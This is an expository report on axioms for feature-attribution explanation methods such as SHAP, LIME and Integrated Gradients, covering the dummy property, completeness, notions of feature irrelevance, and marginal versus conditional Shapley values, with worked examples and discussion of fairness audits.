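# Axiomatic properties of explanation methods: dummy, causal relevance, stability and counterfactual consistency

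## What does it mean to judge an explanation method by axioms?

Explanation methods are procedures for identifying which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. The most common kind gives each input feature a score. For a model that predicts diabetes, the features might include blood glucose and body mass index. A doctor may use these scores to help decide whether to believe a prediction, and an auditor may use them to check whether a lending model relied on an applicant's sex. Researchers judge the methods partly by axioms, which are formal properties they argue any good method should have. For example, the dummy property requires a score of zero for any feature on which the model does not depend. These axioms are requirements that people propose and defend rather than self-evident truths, and several are disputed.

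### Scores without an answer key

A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), such as the probability of diabetes. An explanation method gives each feature a score, φ₁ to φ_d, to show which features produced that number, but nobody has the correct scores to compare them with.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a standard diabetes dataset and used four well-known methods to explain the same positive prediction for one patient. SHAP ranked glucose first and scored body mass index as evidence against diabetes, whereas Integrated Gradients scored body mass index as evidence for diabetes and blood pressure as evidence against it.

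In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altered data, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved explanation method. One such test deletes the top-ranked features and checks whether the prediction collapses, but an image with missing pixels may look like nothing the network met in training, and its output can fall for that reason alone. Another checks whether the scores land inside a box that a human has drawn around the object, but a network may really use the leaf under a butterfly to recognise the butterfly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, add that human judges prefer explanations that match their own expectations, which penalises a method for faithfully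 explaining a strange model.

Even for a linear model, the right explanation depends on the question, although some benchmarks treat the coefficients as the correct answer. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000, even though the second has a much larger coefficient. An investor can use the coefficients to decide where to put the next dollar, but to see where the existing money came from, she needs the product of each coefficient and the amount invested.

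*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, points out that a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. For sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, but the whole output of 1 comes from cos(x₂). Strictly, an attribution is a list of contributions, though the literature often uses the word for slopes too.

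### Compared with what?

A feature's contribution is measured against a reference input, called the baseline and written x′. The figure of 105,000 dollars is implicitly measured against investing nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by analogy with blame, since people who blame an event on a cause have in mind how things would have gone without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image network and an embedding vector of zeros for a text network. A baseline can also be a whole distribution, such as the training data.

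Many methods also need to know what the model would output if only some of the features counted as known. The value function v(S) supplies this for every set S of features. Since most models can't accept half an input, something has to fill the gaps, and there are three common ways of doing it:

- Take the unknown features from a single baseline, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- Draw the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, and average the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This is the marginal value function.
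- Draw the unknown features from the data given the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the conditional value function.

The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent and can differ a good deal otherwise. Let f = x₁·x₂, and suppose the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. For x = (1, 1) with only x₁ known, the marginal rule draws x₂ = 1 half the time, so v({1}) = 1/2. The conditional rule always draws x₂ = 1, because x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, so v({1}) = 1. The marginal rule also runs the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, argues for distrusting the marginal version when features are strongly dependent, because the model's output at such points has little practical relevance.

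### The methods

Gradient saliency is the oldest of the methods discussed below. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and use its absolute value as the pixel's saliency. This amounts to replacing the network with its best linear approximation near the image. The method uses no baseline, and it measures how sensitive the class score is to small changes in a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributed to that score.

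LIME also fits a linear model near x, but it does so by sampling, so it needs no access to the inside of f. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input as a set of on/off components, such as the words in a document or patches of an image. The algorithm then switches off random subsets of components, runs f on each altered input z, and gives each result a weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), which shrinks as the distance D from the original grows. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results and presents the model's coefficients as the explanation, with at most K of them non-zero so that a person can read them.

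Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects slopes along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. Multiplying the average slope by the distance travelled gives a contribution.

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features play the part of players and v(S) is the payoff to a team S:

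φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is what i adds when it joins S. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution when features are added in random order.

For example, let f = x₁·x₂ at x = (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), and fill unknown features from the baseline. Then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 0, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 1. If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 2 contributes 1. If feature 2 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 1 contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2). The formula gives the same value for feature 1, since both of its weights are 1/2 and φ₁ = 1/2·(0 − 0) + 1/2·(1 − 0) = 1/2.

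IG gives the same answer by a different calculation. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals α along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show how much IG depends on the baseline. For the same model and prediction, moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the attribution to (0, 1), because only the second feature then differs from the baseline.

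Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP as the Shapley values of the conditional value function. To make the computation feasible, they proposed an approximation that assumes features are independent, which turns the conditional value function into the marginal one. The name SHAP therefore came to refer to two different quantities, which researchers now often distinguish as marginal and conditional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's recovers Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting of the samples and no penalty on complexity.

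### Completeness, symmetry and linearity

Completeness requires the scores to account for the whole change in output from baseline to input:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average prediction over that distribution replaces f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues think the property matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, for example to set an insurance premium, and less when only the top label counts. The property is also called efficiency (in game theory), summation-to-delta and local accuracy.

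Symmetry requires features that play the same role to receive equal scores. If swapping features i and j never changes f, and if xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ. In the product example with baseline (0, 0), completeness makes the two scores sum to 1 and symmetry makes them equal, so any method with both properties must return (1/2, 1/2). With baseline (1, 0), the features have different baseline values, so symmetry does not apply and the scores (0, 1) violate neither property.

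Linearity concerns sums of models:

φ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φ(f₁) + b·φ(f₂)

If we add 3·x₁ to the product model and keep the baseline at (0, 0), linearity adds 3 to feature 1's score and nothing to feature 2's, so the scores become (3.5, 0.5). The usual defence of linearity, from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, is that an attribution forces a linear description onto a function, so it should preserve any linear structure the function already has. I find linearity less obviously appealing than the other two axioms, since it is as much a mathematical convenience as a property a user would demand.

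Sundararajan and Najmi also identify an ambiguity that affects every claim about SHAP. Shapley's axioms apply to the value function v, and Shapley values always satisfy them in that sense, but people who read an attribution want to know about the model f. Whether the axioms also hold for f depends on how v fills in the unknown features.

### Proof and measurement

"IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem with a short proof. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output along the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope of f in xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The argument for Shapley values is even shorter. In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅), so their averages over all orders do too.

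One counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in output from a baseline. The gradient of x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) is (1, 1), which sums to 2, but the output rises by only 1 from the baseline (0, 0). Gradient saliency therefore lacks completeness, and no benchmark result could change that. This is hardly a criticism of Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted a ranking of pixels. As Sarpong and Commey put it, axioms are attractive because such results concern the method itself and are not hypotheses about a dataset. The results also hold for models not yet trained, provided those models meet the theorem's assumptions. Integrated gradients (IG), for instance, needs gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees.

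A metric, unlike an axiom, is a score computed for explanations of a particular model, usually averaged over a dataset. Ancona and colleagues use one idea as both an axiom and a metric. Their property sensitivity-n holds if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. In the product example, n = 1 requires φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 1, since setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. But n = 2 requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, so no pair of scores can satisfy both conditions. They proved that the methods they compared satisfy the property for every n only when the model behaves linearly.

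So they measured how close each method came. For each n, they drew one hundred random sets of features, computed the correlation between summed scores and output drops, and averaged it over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion, which zeroes one feature at a time and records the drop, best identified the few most important features, but its correlation fell as n grew. They recommend IG and related methods for capturing the joint effect of many features. These findings cover some image and text networks from 2017 or earlier, and someone with a different architecture would have to repeat the measurements.

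Either kind of test can reward a worthless explanation. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and they note that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score. A method can satisfy completeness just as easily by always assigning the entire difference f(x) − f(x′) to the first feature. This method also satisfies linearity, but it fails symmetry and the dummy property, so researchers impose axioms in groups and ask whether only one method satisfies every axiom in some group.

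It also matters whether a property belongs to one explanation or to the method. You can check completeness on a single explanation by adding up the scores, but linearity relates the explanations of three models. A method may satisfy a property on every input tested and still fail on the next. A computed explanation may also slightly violate a property that has been proven for the method. Proofs about IG concern the exact integral, while a program adds up perhaps 20 to 300 slopes along the line, so its scores may not add up exactly to the total.

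### Names that clash

Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers in this field use one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity. "Sensitivity" is probably the worst offender:

- For Sundararajan and colleagues it is a pair of axioms. Sensitivity(a) says that if input and baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sensitivity(b) is the dummy property, and goes by that name from here on.
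- For Yeh and colleagues it is the amount by which an explanation moves under small changes to the input, so less is better. Below, this comes under stability.
- Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, keeps its full name.
- In the geoscience study it is the slope of the output. Below, that is simply the gradient.
- In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to a critique of explanation methods, it means that explanations change when someone replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. Below, this is the randomisation test.

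A paper can thus praise a method for being sensitive while another faults it for the same word.

"Consistency" is nearly as ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee use it to mean that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. This report calls that rule monotone consistency. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations. The review extends it to implementation invariance, the requirement that two models computing the same function get the same attributions. Black (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, applies the word to counterfactual examples, altered inputs that change a model's prediction, and asks whether they still do so after retraining. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis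 of variance* (2024) uses "ancestral consistency" to describe what stays the same when someone adds variables to a causal graph.

Researchers often use "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably, and the 2022 review calls much the same idea "continuity". Here, stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Researchers often state this as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the explanation can change as the input changes. The review also uses "completeness" more broadly, for how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. Here, it means only that the scores add up.

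"Counterfactual consistency" has no settled definition. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even "counterfactual" has no single definition. One candidate, which Chen and colleagues report from work on fairness, compares the explanations for a person before and after their recorded gender is changed, and requires the explanation to change by about as much as the prediction. The looser working definition used below is that what an explanation implies about changing a feature should agree with what the model does when the feature changes. Even the product example is hard to judge by this definition. Feature 1 has a score of 1/2, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 1. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the score should be read as a forecast of that change.

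## What does the dummy property require, and what does it guarantee?

The dummy property requires a score of zero for a feature that makes no difference. The difference can be to the game v(S) or to the model f, so there are two versions:

- In the game: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S that leaves out i, then φᵢ = 0.
- In the model: if changing xᵢ alone never changes f, whatever values the other features have, then φᵢ = 0.

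Game theorists call a feature that meets the first condition a null player. Shapley values always satisfy the game version, because all of a null player's marginal contributions are zero and so is their average. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), a paper on computing marginal Shapley values for decision trees, adds that removing null players leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged. For example, if we give the product model x₁·x₂ a third feature that it doesn't use, the scores at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the first two are the same as without the third feature. Removing null players also reduces computation. If a tree uses only 5 of 100 features, the computation needs 2⁵ = 32 sets of features instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

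Whether Shapley values also satisfy the model version depends on how v fills in unknown features. They do under the marginal rule. Adding feature i to S replaces a random draw of Xᵢ with the actual value xᵢ, and a model that ignores the feature returns the same output either way, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). The same argument works for a single baseline. It fails for the conditional rule because learning xᵢ can change which values the other features are likely to take. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) therefore states the model version as a separate axiom, "functional null", which conditional Shapley values fail even though they satisfy the game version. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), conditional Shapley values do assign zero to an unused feature if it is independent of the others.

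A feature can also be a null player in the game even though the model uses it. In the product example with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), feature 1 has the same value in both, so switching it from one to the other doesn't change the output. The game describes only one prediction, so feature 1 being a null player doesn't mean that f ignores it on every possible input.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the model version Sensitivity(b). IG satisfies it because the slope with respect to an unused feature is zero at every point on the line, which makes the integral zero. From here on, "dummy property" means the model version.

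### Missingness

SHAP's missingness property sounds similar to the dummy property, but it is a condition on the input. Lundberg and Lee describe the explained input with switches zᵢ, which are 1 for components that are present and 0 for those that are absent, and write the explanation as φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ. Missingness requires φᵢ = 0 whenever zᵢ = 0 in the explained input.

A spam filter might rely heavily on the word "lottery" and ignore the word "the". For an email that contains "the" but not "lottery", missingness requires a zero score for "lottery", although the filter depends on it. The dummy property requires a zero score for "the", and missingness doesn't apply to that word. Missingness places no constraint on the scores for a table row with every field present.

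The rule is needed because completeness does not restrict the score of an absent component. Such a component adds φᵢ × 0 to the sum, so the total would be correct even if φᵢ were a million. Lundberg and Lee had to exclude these nonzero scores to extend Shapley's uniqueness result to their class of explanations.

Missingness can also conflict with other axioms if they are stated carelessly. Van Batenburg (2025) shows this in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* with a two-component example. The output is the number of components switched on, and only the first is present in the explained input. Missingness requires φ₂ = 0. The two components play the same role in the model, so symmetry requires φ₁ = 0 as well. But the output is 1 with the first component on and 0 with both off, so completeness requires φ₁ = 1. Van Batenburg resolves this by applying symmetry only to components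 that are present.

Papers use the name "missingness" for different rules. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses it for the null-player rule. Sarpong and Commey use it for the rule that a feature whose value equals its baseline gets zero. With a single baseline, such a feature is a null player, as feature 1 was in the product example, so Shapley values satisfy that rule automatically.

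### What a non-zero score proves

The dummy property is useful in practice because, if every unused feature scores zero, any feature with a non-zero score must be one that the model uses. An auditor who finds a non-zero IG score for sex in a lending model therefore has proof that the model's output depends on sex, without assuming anything about the data.

A non-zero IG score means that the output responds to the feature somewhere on the line between the baseline and the applicant. A non-zero Shapley value with a single baseline means that switching the feature changes the output in at least one combination of the other features. Neither score shows that changing only the applicant's recorded sex would change the decision. These conclusions hold only for exact scores, because a score estimated from random samples may differ from zero by chance.

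### Why a zero score proves much less

The converse of the dummy property, that the model ignores any feature with a score of zero, can fail even when the model has only one feature. Let f = x₁(1 − x₁), with baseline x₁ = 0 and input x₁ = 1. The output is 0 at both points, so completeness requires a score of 0. Yet f depends on x₁, since it rises to 1/4 halfway between them. IG adds a gain of 1/4 over the first half of the line to a loss of 1/4 over the second. Sensitivity(a) does not rule out this zero score, because it applies only when the predictions at the baseline and the input differ.

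A feature's contributions to its Shapley value can cancel in the same way across combinations of features. Let f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. For features that are 0 or 1, this is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one feature is 1. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, which is 0. Feature 2 also scores 0 by symmetry, even though changing either feature alone always changes the output.

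Checking more predictions shows that both features matter in this example, since feature 1 scores 1 at (1, 0) and feature 2 scores 1 at (0, 1). Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can still discard a feature the model depends on. They constructed a model on data that lie on a ring in the plane. Feature 1 has a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output there depends on it. This is possible because the marginal rule combines coordinates from different data points, so it also runs the model on points off the ring. They used a linear program to choose the outputs at those points so that the contributions to feature 1's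 SHAP value cancelled.

The same paper proves a converse that does hold over every combination of values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur together. If a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at all of those points, the model ignores the feature throughout that region. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data table independently before computing the scores. After shuffling, a small average score also limits how much the feature can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this directly for KernelSHAP, the usual regression-based approximation, regardless of how well it approximates the true SHAP values. Shuffling is a simple precaution for anyone who uses SHAP to drop features, though the ring is an artificial case and they do not show how often ordinary models behave like it.

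### Irrelevant in what sense?

So far "irrelevant" has meant that the model ignores a feature. A scientist who asks whether a gene matters to a disease may mean something else entirely. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define the main alternatives, where Y is the outcome to predict. Feature j is irrelevant in each sense under the following condition:

- Global functional: f does not depend on xⱼ anywhere. This is the condition in the dummy property.
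- Local functional: f does not depend on xⱼ in some neighbourhood of the input x.
- Pointwise functional: the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ is zero at x.
- Marginal statistical: Xⱼ and Y are independent.
- Conditional statistical: Xⱼ and Y are independent given all the other features.
- Risk-based: within a chosen class of models, the lowest achievable prediction error is the same with and without Xⱼ.
- Causal: intervening to set Xⱼ to one value or another makes no difference to the distribution of Y.

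For smooth models, a globally irrelevant feature is also locally irrelevant, and a locally irrelevant feature is also pointwise irrelevant. The converses are false. The function min(x, 1) is flat around x = 2, so x is locally irrelevant there but not globally irrelevant. The slope of x(1 − x) is zero at its peak, so x is pointwise irrelevant there, but it is not locally irrelevant because any small step away from the peak changes the output.

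The other notions coincide only under extra assumptions:

- Global functional and conditional irrelevance agree if Y equals f(X) with no noise and the other features do not determine Xⱼ, along with some smoothness conditions.
- Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree if the model class is rich enough and the measure of error rewards getting the whole distribution of Y right. Squared error checks only the average.
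- Marginal and causal irrelevance agree if an experimenter assigned Xⱼ at random.
- Conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance if Xⱼ is independent of the other features.

XOR shows why the last implication does not reverse. Toss two fair coins and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Either coin alone says nothing about Y, so each is marginally irrelevant, but once you know one coin, the other settles Y. (Another example in the paper, meant to separate the same two notions, doesn't work. It sets Y = X₁ and makes X₂ an unrelated coin, but X₂ then adds nothing once X₁ is known, so it is irrelevant in both senses.)

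### Which methods test for which notion

Raskutti and colleagues then ask which notion each method targets and what its scores guarantee. Like the dummy property, most of the guarantees ensure that an irrelevant feature scores zero, but not that a feature scoring zero is irrelevant. These are labeled "one-way" in the table. An "exact" guarantee ensures both. All the guarantees apply to ideal scores, computed with unlimited data.

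| Method | Notion of irrelevance | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency maps | Functional, near the input | One-way |
| IG | Functional, along the line from the baseline | One-way |
| Correlation | Marginal statistical | One-way |
| Mutual information | Marginal statistical | Exact |
| Knockoffs | Conditional statistical | Limits the expected share of false discoveries |
| LOCO | Risk-based | Exact |
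| SAGE | Risk-based | None |
| Causal Shapley values | Causal | One-way |

The knockoffs method compares each feature with a synthetic one that has the same correlations but no extra information about Y. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) refits the model without a feature and records how much the error rises. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide the model's predictive accuracy over a whole dataset among its features.

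SAGE doesn't guarantee zero credit for features that are irrelevant in the risk-based sense, because it averages over all sets of features. Suppose X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences Y directly. X₁ is irrelevant in this sense because it doesn't improve predictions of Y once X₃ is known. But X₁ does improve predictions when added to sets that lack both X₂ and X₃, so SAGE gives it credit.

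### The experiments

To see how much the choice of notion matters, Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were pure noise. They generated seven datasets of each kind at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 rows). For most methods they used the true formula for the outcome instead of a fitted model, so that training errors would not affect the comparison. They then computed the share of each method's total score that went to irrelevant features under each notion, using the same scores throughout. The paper shows these shares as colours without printing the values, so its results are qualitative.

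In one design, the six designed features form three pairs, each with a feature that the formula uses and a noisy copy that it ignores. Correlation gave high scores to the copies because they track the outcome. Knockoffs pushed the copies' scores to zero and separated them from the originals better as the data grew. In another design, the formula uses both members of each pair. IG gave both members high scores, as a functional method should. LOCO gave all six features near-zero scores that were hard to tell apart from noise, because removing one member of a pair barely hurts prediction while its near-duplicate remains.

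Someone benchmarking LOCO against IG on the second design could find either method better, depending on which features they had marked as irrelevant. I think this is the most useful lesson of the simulations. I would be more cautious about the paper's causal labels. In a design built from XOR-like pairs of independent features, the paper marks every designed feature as causally relevant. But intervening to set one of them leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so it meets the paper's definition of causally irrelevant.

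A small image test shows the difference between measuring a network's slope only at the image and measuring it along the whole line from the baseline to the image. The researchers explained a network's predictions for ten handwritten zeros, the five it was most confident about and the five it was least confident about. Saliency was close to zero for the confidently recognised images because the network's output had flattened out there. IG still gave clear scores because it also adds up slopes from earlier on the line, where the output was still changing.

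They also applied twelve methods to 461 tumour samples, 362 ductal and 99 lobular, with 300 molecular features each. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, distinguished the two types with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The forest's predicted probability changes sharply with the protein beta-catenin, and IG, discretised into 64 steps, gave this protein a high score. Knockoffs gave no evidence that beta-catenin carried information beyond the other features. The forest's average prediction hardly changed with one microRNA, but knockoffs and the lasso, a sparse linear regression, both ranked it highly.

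These disagreements fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows which of the 300 features are irrelevant in any of the senses. Also, knockoffs and the lasso analyse the data directly while IG analyses the forest, so some of the disagreement may reflect what the forest failed to learn.

### A protected attribute that the model ignores

The choice of notion matters in audits for discrimination. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants for a loan work full-time, and a lending model approves exactly the applicants who work full-time. Men then get loans at twice the rate of women, but the model never uses sex, so any method with the dummy property correctly gives sex a score of zero for every applicant.

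Raskutti and colleagues match common definitions of fairness to notions of irrelevance, and the lending model in the example satisfies some of these definitions and violates others. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, which is marginal statistical irrelevance with the prediction in place of Y. The model fails this requirement. Counterfactual fairness, in their version, requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions, and the model fails this too if sex affects who works full-time. Equalised odds requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome, so whether the model satisfies it depends on who would have repaid.

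The model does pass the test they associate with individual fairness, which is a zero slope in the protected attribute. This is a fairly weak version of the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions, because it doesn't cover how the model treats differences in other features.

An auditor can rely on the dummy property to check whether the model uses the sex field. To find out whether men and women are approved at different rates, the auditor would need to compare those rates directly, because a score of zero for sex is compatible with any gap between them. Conditional Shapley values would give sex a non-zero score here, since knowing an applicant's sex changes how likely they are to work full-time.

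## Which attribution methods give credit to features the model ignores?

Conditional Shapley values are the best-known example of a method that can credit a feature the model ignores, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect or the purpose of the method. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, LIME and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation can also credit an unused feature because of how they compute their scores. Integrated gradients (IG) and exact Shapley values under the marginal rule or with a single baseline never do.

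### A model with a copied feature

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose X₂ always equals X₁ in the data, with both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The model ignores x₂. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to compare the two ways of filling in unknown features. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
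| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. In the data, x₂ = 1 guarantees x₁ = 1, so the conditional rule gives an output of 1. The marginal rule draws x₁ without regard to x₂ and gets an average of 1/2. The Shapley values are then:

- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.
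- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Both pairs sum to 1/2, the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 1/2, so completeness can't settle which is right.

The conditional result is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which concerns the game v rather than the model f. Adding x₂ to the empty set raises the conditional v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a null player in the game, even though the model ignores it.

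### How large the credit can be

Shapley values computed with conditional expectations can give an unused feature as much credit as the only feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model y², which ignores a second feature, x. Nearly all the data are split equally between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare point at (5, 5). The output at the rare point is 25 and the average is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features. Since x = 5 occurs only at that point, knowing x is enough to infer that y = 5. The method therefore gives x half of the 22.5, the same as y.

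They also tested the conditional version of SHAP on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. They fitted a lasso, which kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the seven features the model ignored. Shapley values with a single baseline gave all seven a score of zero.

Part of the diabetes result comes from estimating the conditional expectations by averaging the model's output over patients who matched the explained patient on the known features. Few patients match exactly on a continuous measurement. If all of a patient's values are unique, whichever feature comes first identifies that patient and receives the whole difference from the average, so all ten features get equal scores whatever the model does. Counting patients as matches when they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations helped, but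 the scores then depended on the width chosen. Better estimation would fix this problem but would not remove the 1/4 in the copied-feature example, where the probabilities are exact.

The same dependence on the data can make a feature's score fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. Let f = 100x + y, with the data split equally among (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional Shapley value of y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1), although raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 also tells us that x adds 100 to the output.

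### Linearity and symmetry

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional Shapley values violate linearity. Their example uses the models y² and x at the point (5, 5). When each model is given only the feature it uses, y scores 22.5 for the first and 0 for the second. For the combined model y² + x, the output is 30 and the average is 3.5, and each feature gets half the difference, or 13.25. Linearity would require y to score 22.5, the sum of its scores for the two separate models.

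This counterexample works only because the list of features changes between the calculations. If both features are included throughout, y's score is 11.25 for the model y² and 2 for the model x, which add up to 13.25. In general, the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so conditional Shapley values are linear as long as the features and their distribution stay fixed. The example is another case of the dummy problem, because deleting a column that the model ignores changes the scores of the other features. This matters in practice, for example to someone who explains a forest one tree at a time, using only the features in each tree.

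Their symmetry example applies to both marginal and conditional values. Let f = x + y, where x and y are independent. x is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and y is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. At (2, 2), x scores 1 − p and y scores 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, x scores 0.1 and y scores 0.9, although the model treats them identically and they have the same value.

Janzing and colleagues reply that this is the right answer because the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and a value of 2 is ordinary for x but unusual for y. A feature exactly at its mean would contribute nothing to the difference. Their reply is convincing because the symmetry axiom for a single baseline already applies only to features with the same baseline value, and two features with different distributions have, in effect, different baselines.

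### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues treat the choice of value function as a causal question about the computer program. They distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. A person's education may affect their income, or a third factor may affect both. The entered numbers cause the program's output, but changing one of them does not change the others.

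To measure the effect of the inputs in S, then, one should set them to the explained values and let the rest vary as they normally do. The remaining inputs keep their correlations with one another but lose any connection to those in S. The average output under this intervention is the marginal value function. The calculation needs no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. (Causal versions of SHAP, which do use such knowledge, come up in the section on causal graphs.)

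According to the causal argument, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the correct quantity for SHAP to compute, contrary to the usual account. On this view, researchers who tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately were making SHAP worse.

### The argument for conditional values

The marginal rule has to run the model on inputs that may be impossible. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census dataset, where the rule can combine "never married" with "husband". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two values and drawing the third from another row almost always produces a row in which the third is not their product. The model was not trained on such rows, so its output on them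 may be arbitrary, yet that output affects the explanation of an ordinary row.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on a synthetic outlier-detection task. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all 20 values cluster around the same number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five values cluster around one of these numbers and the rest around the other. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified every outlier, and a correct explanation should give its five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal rule combines feature values from 0-type and 1-type points, and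 the forest flags many of the resulting points as outliers.

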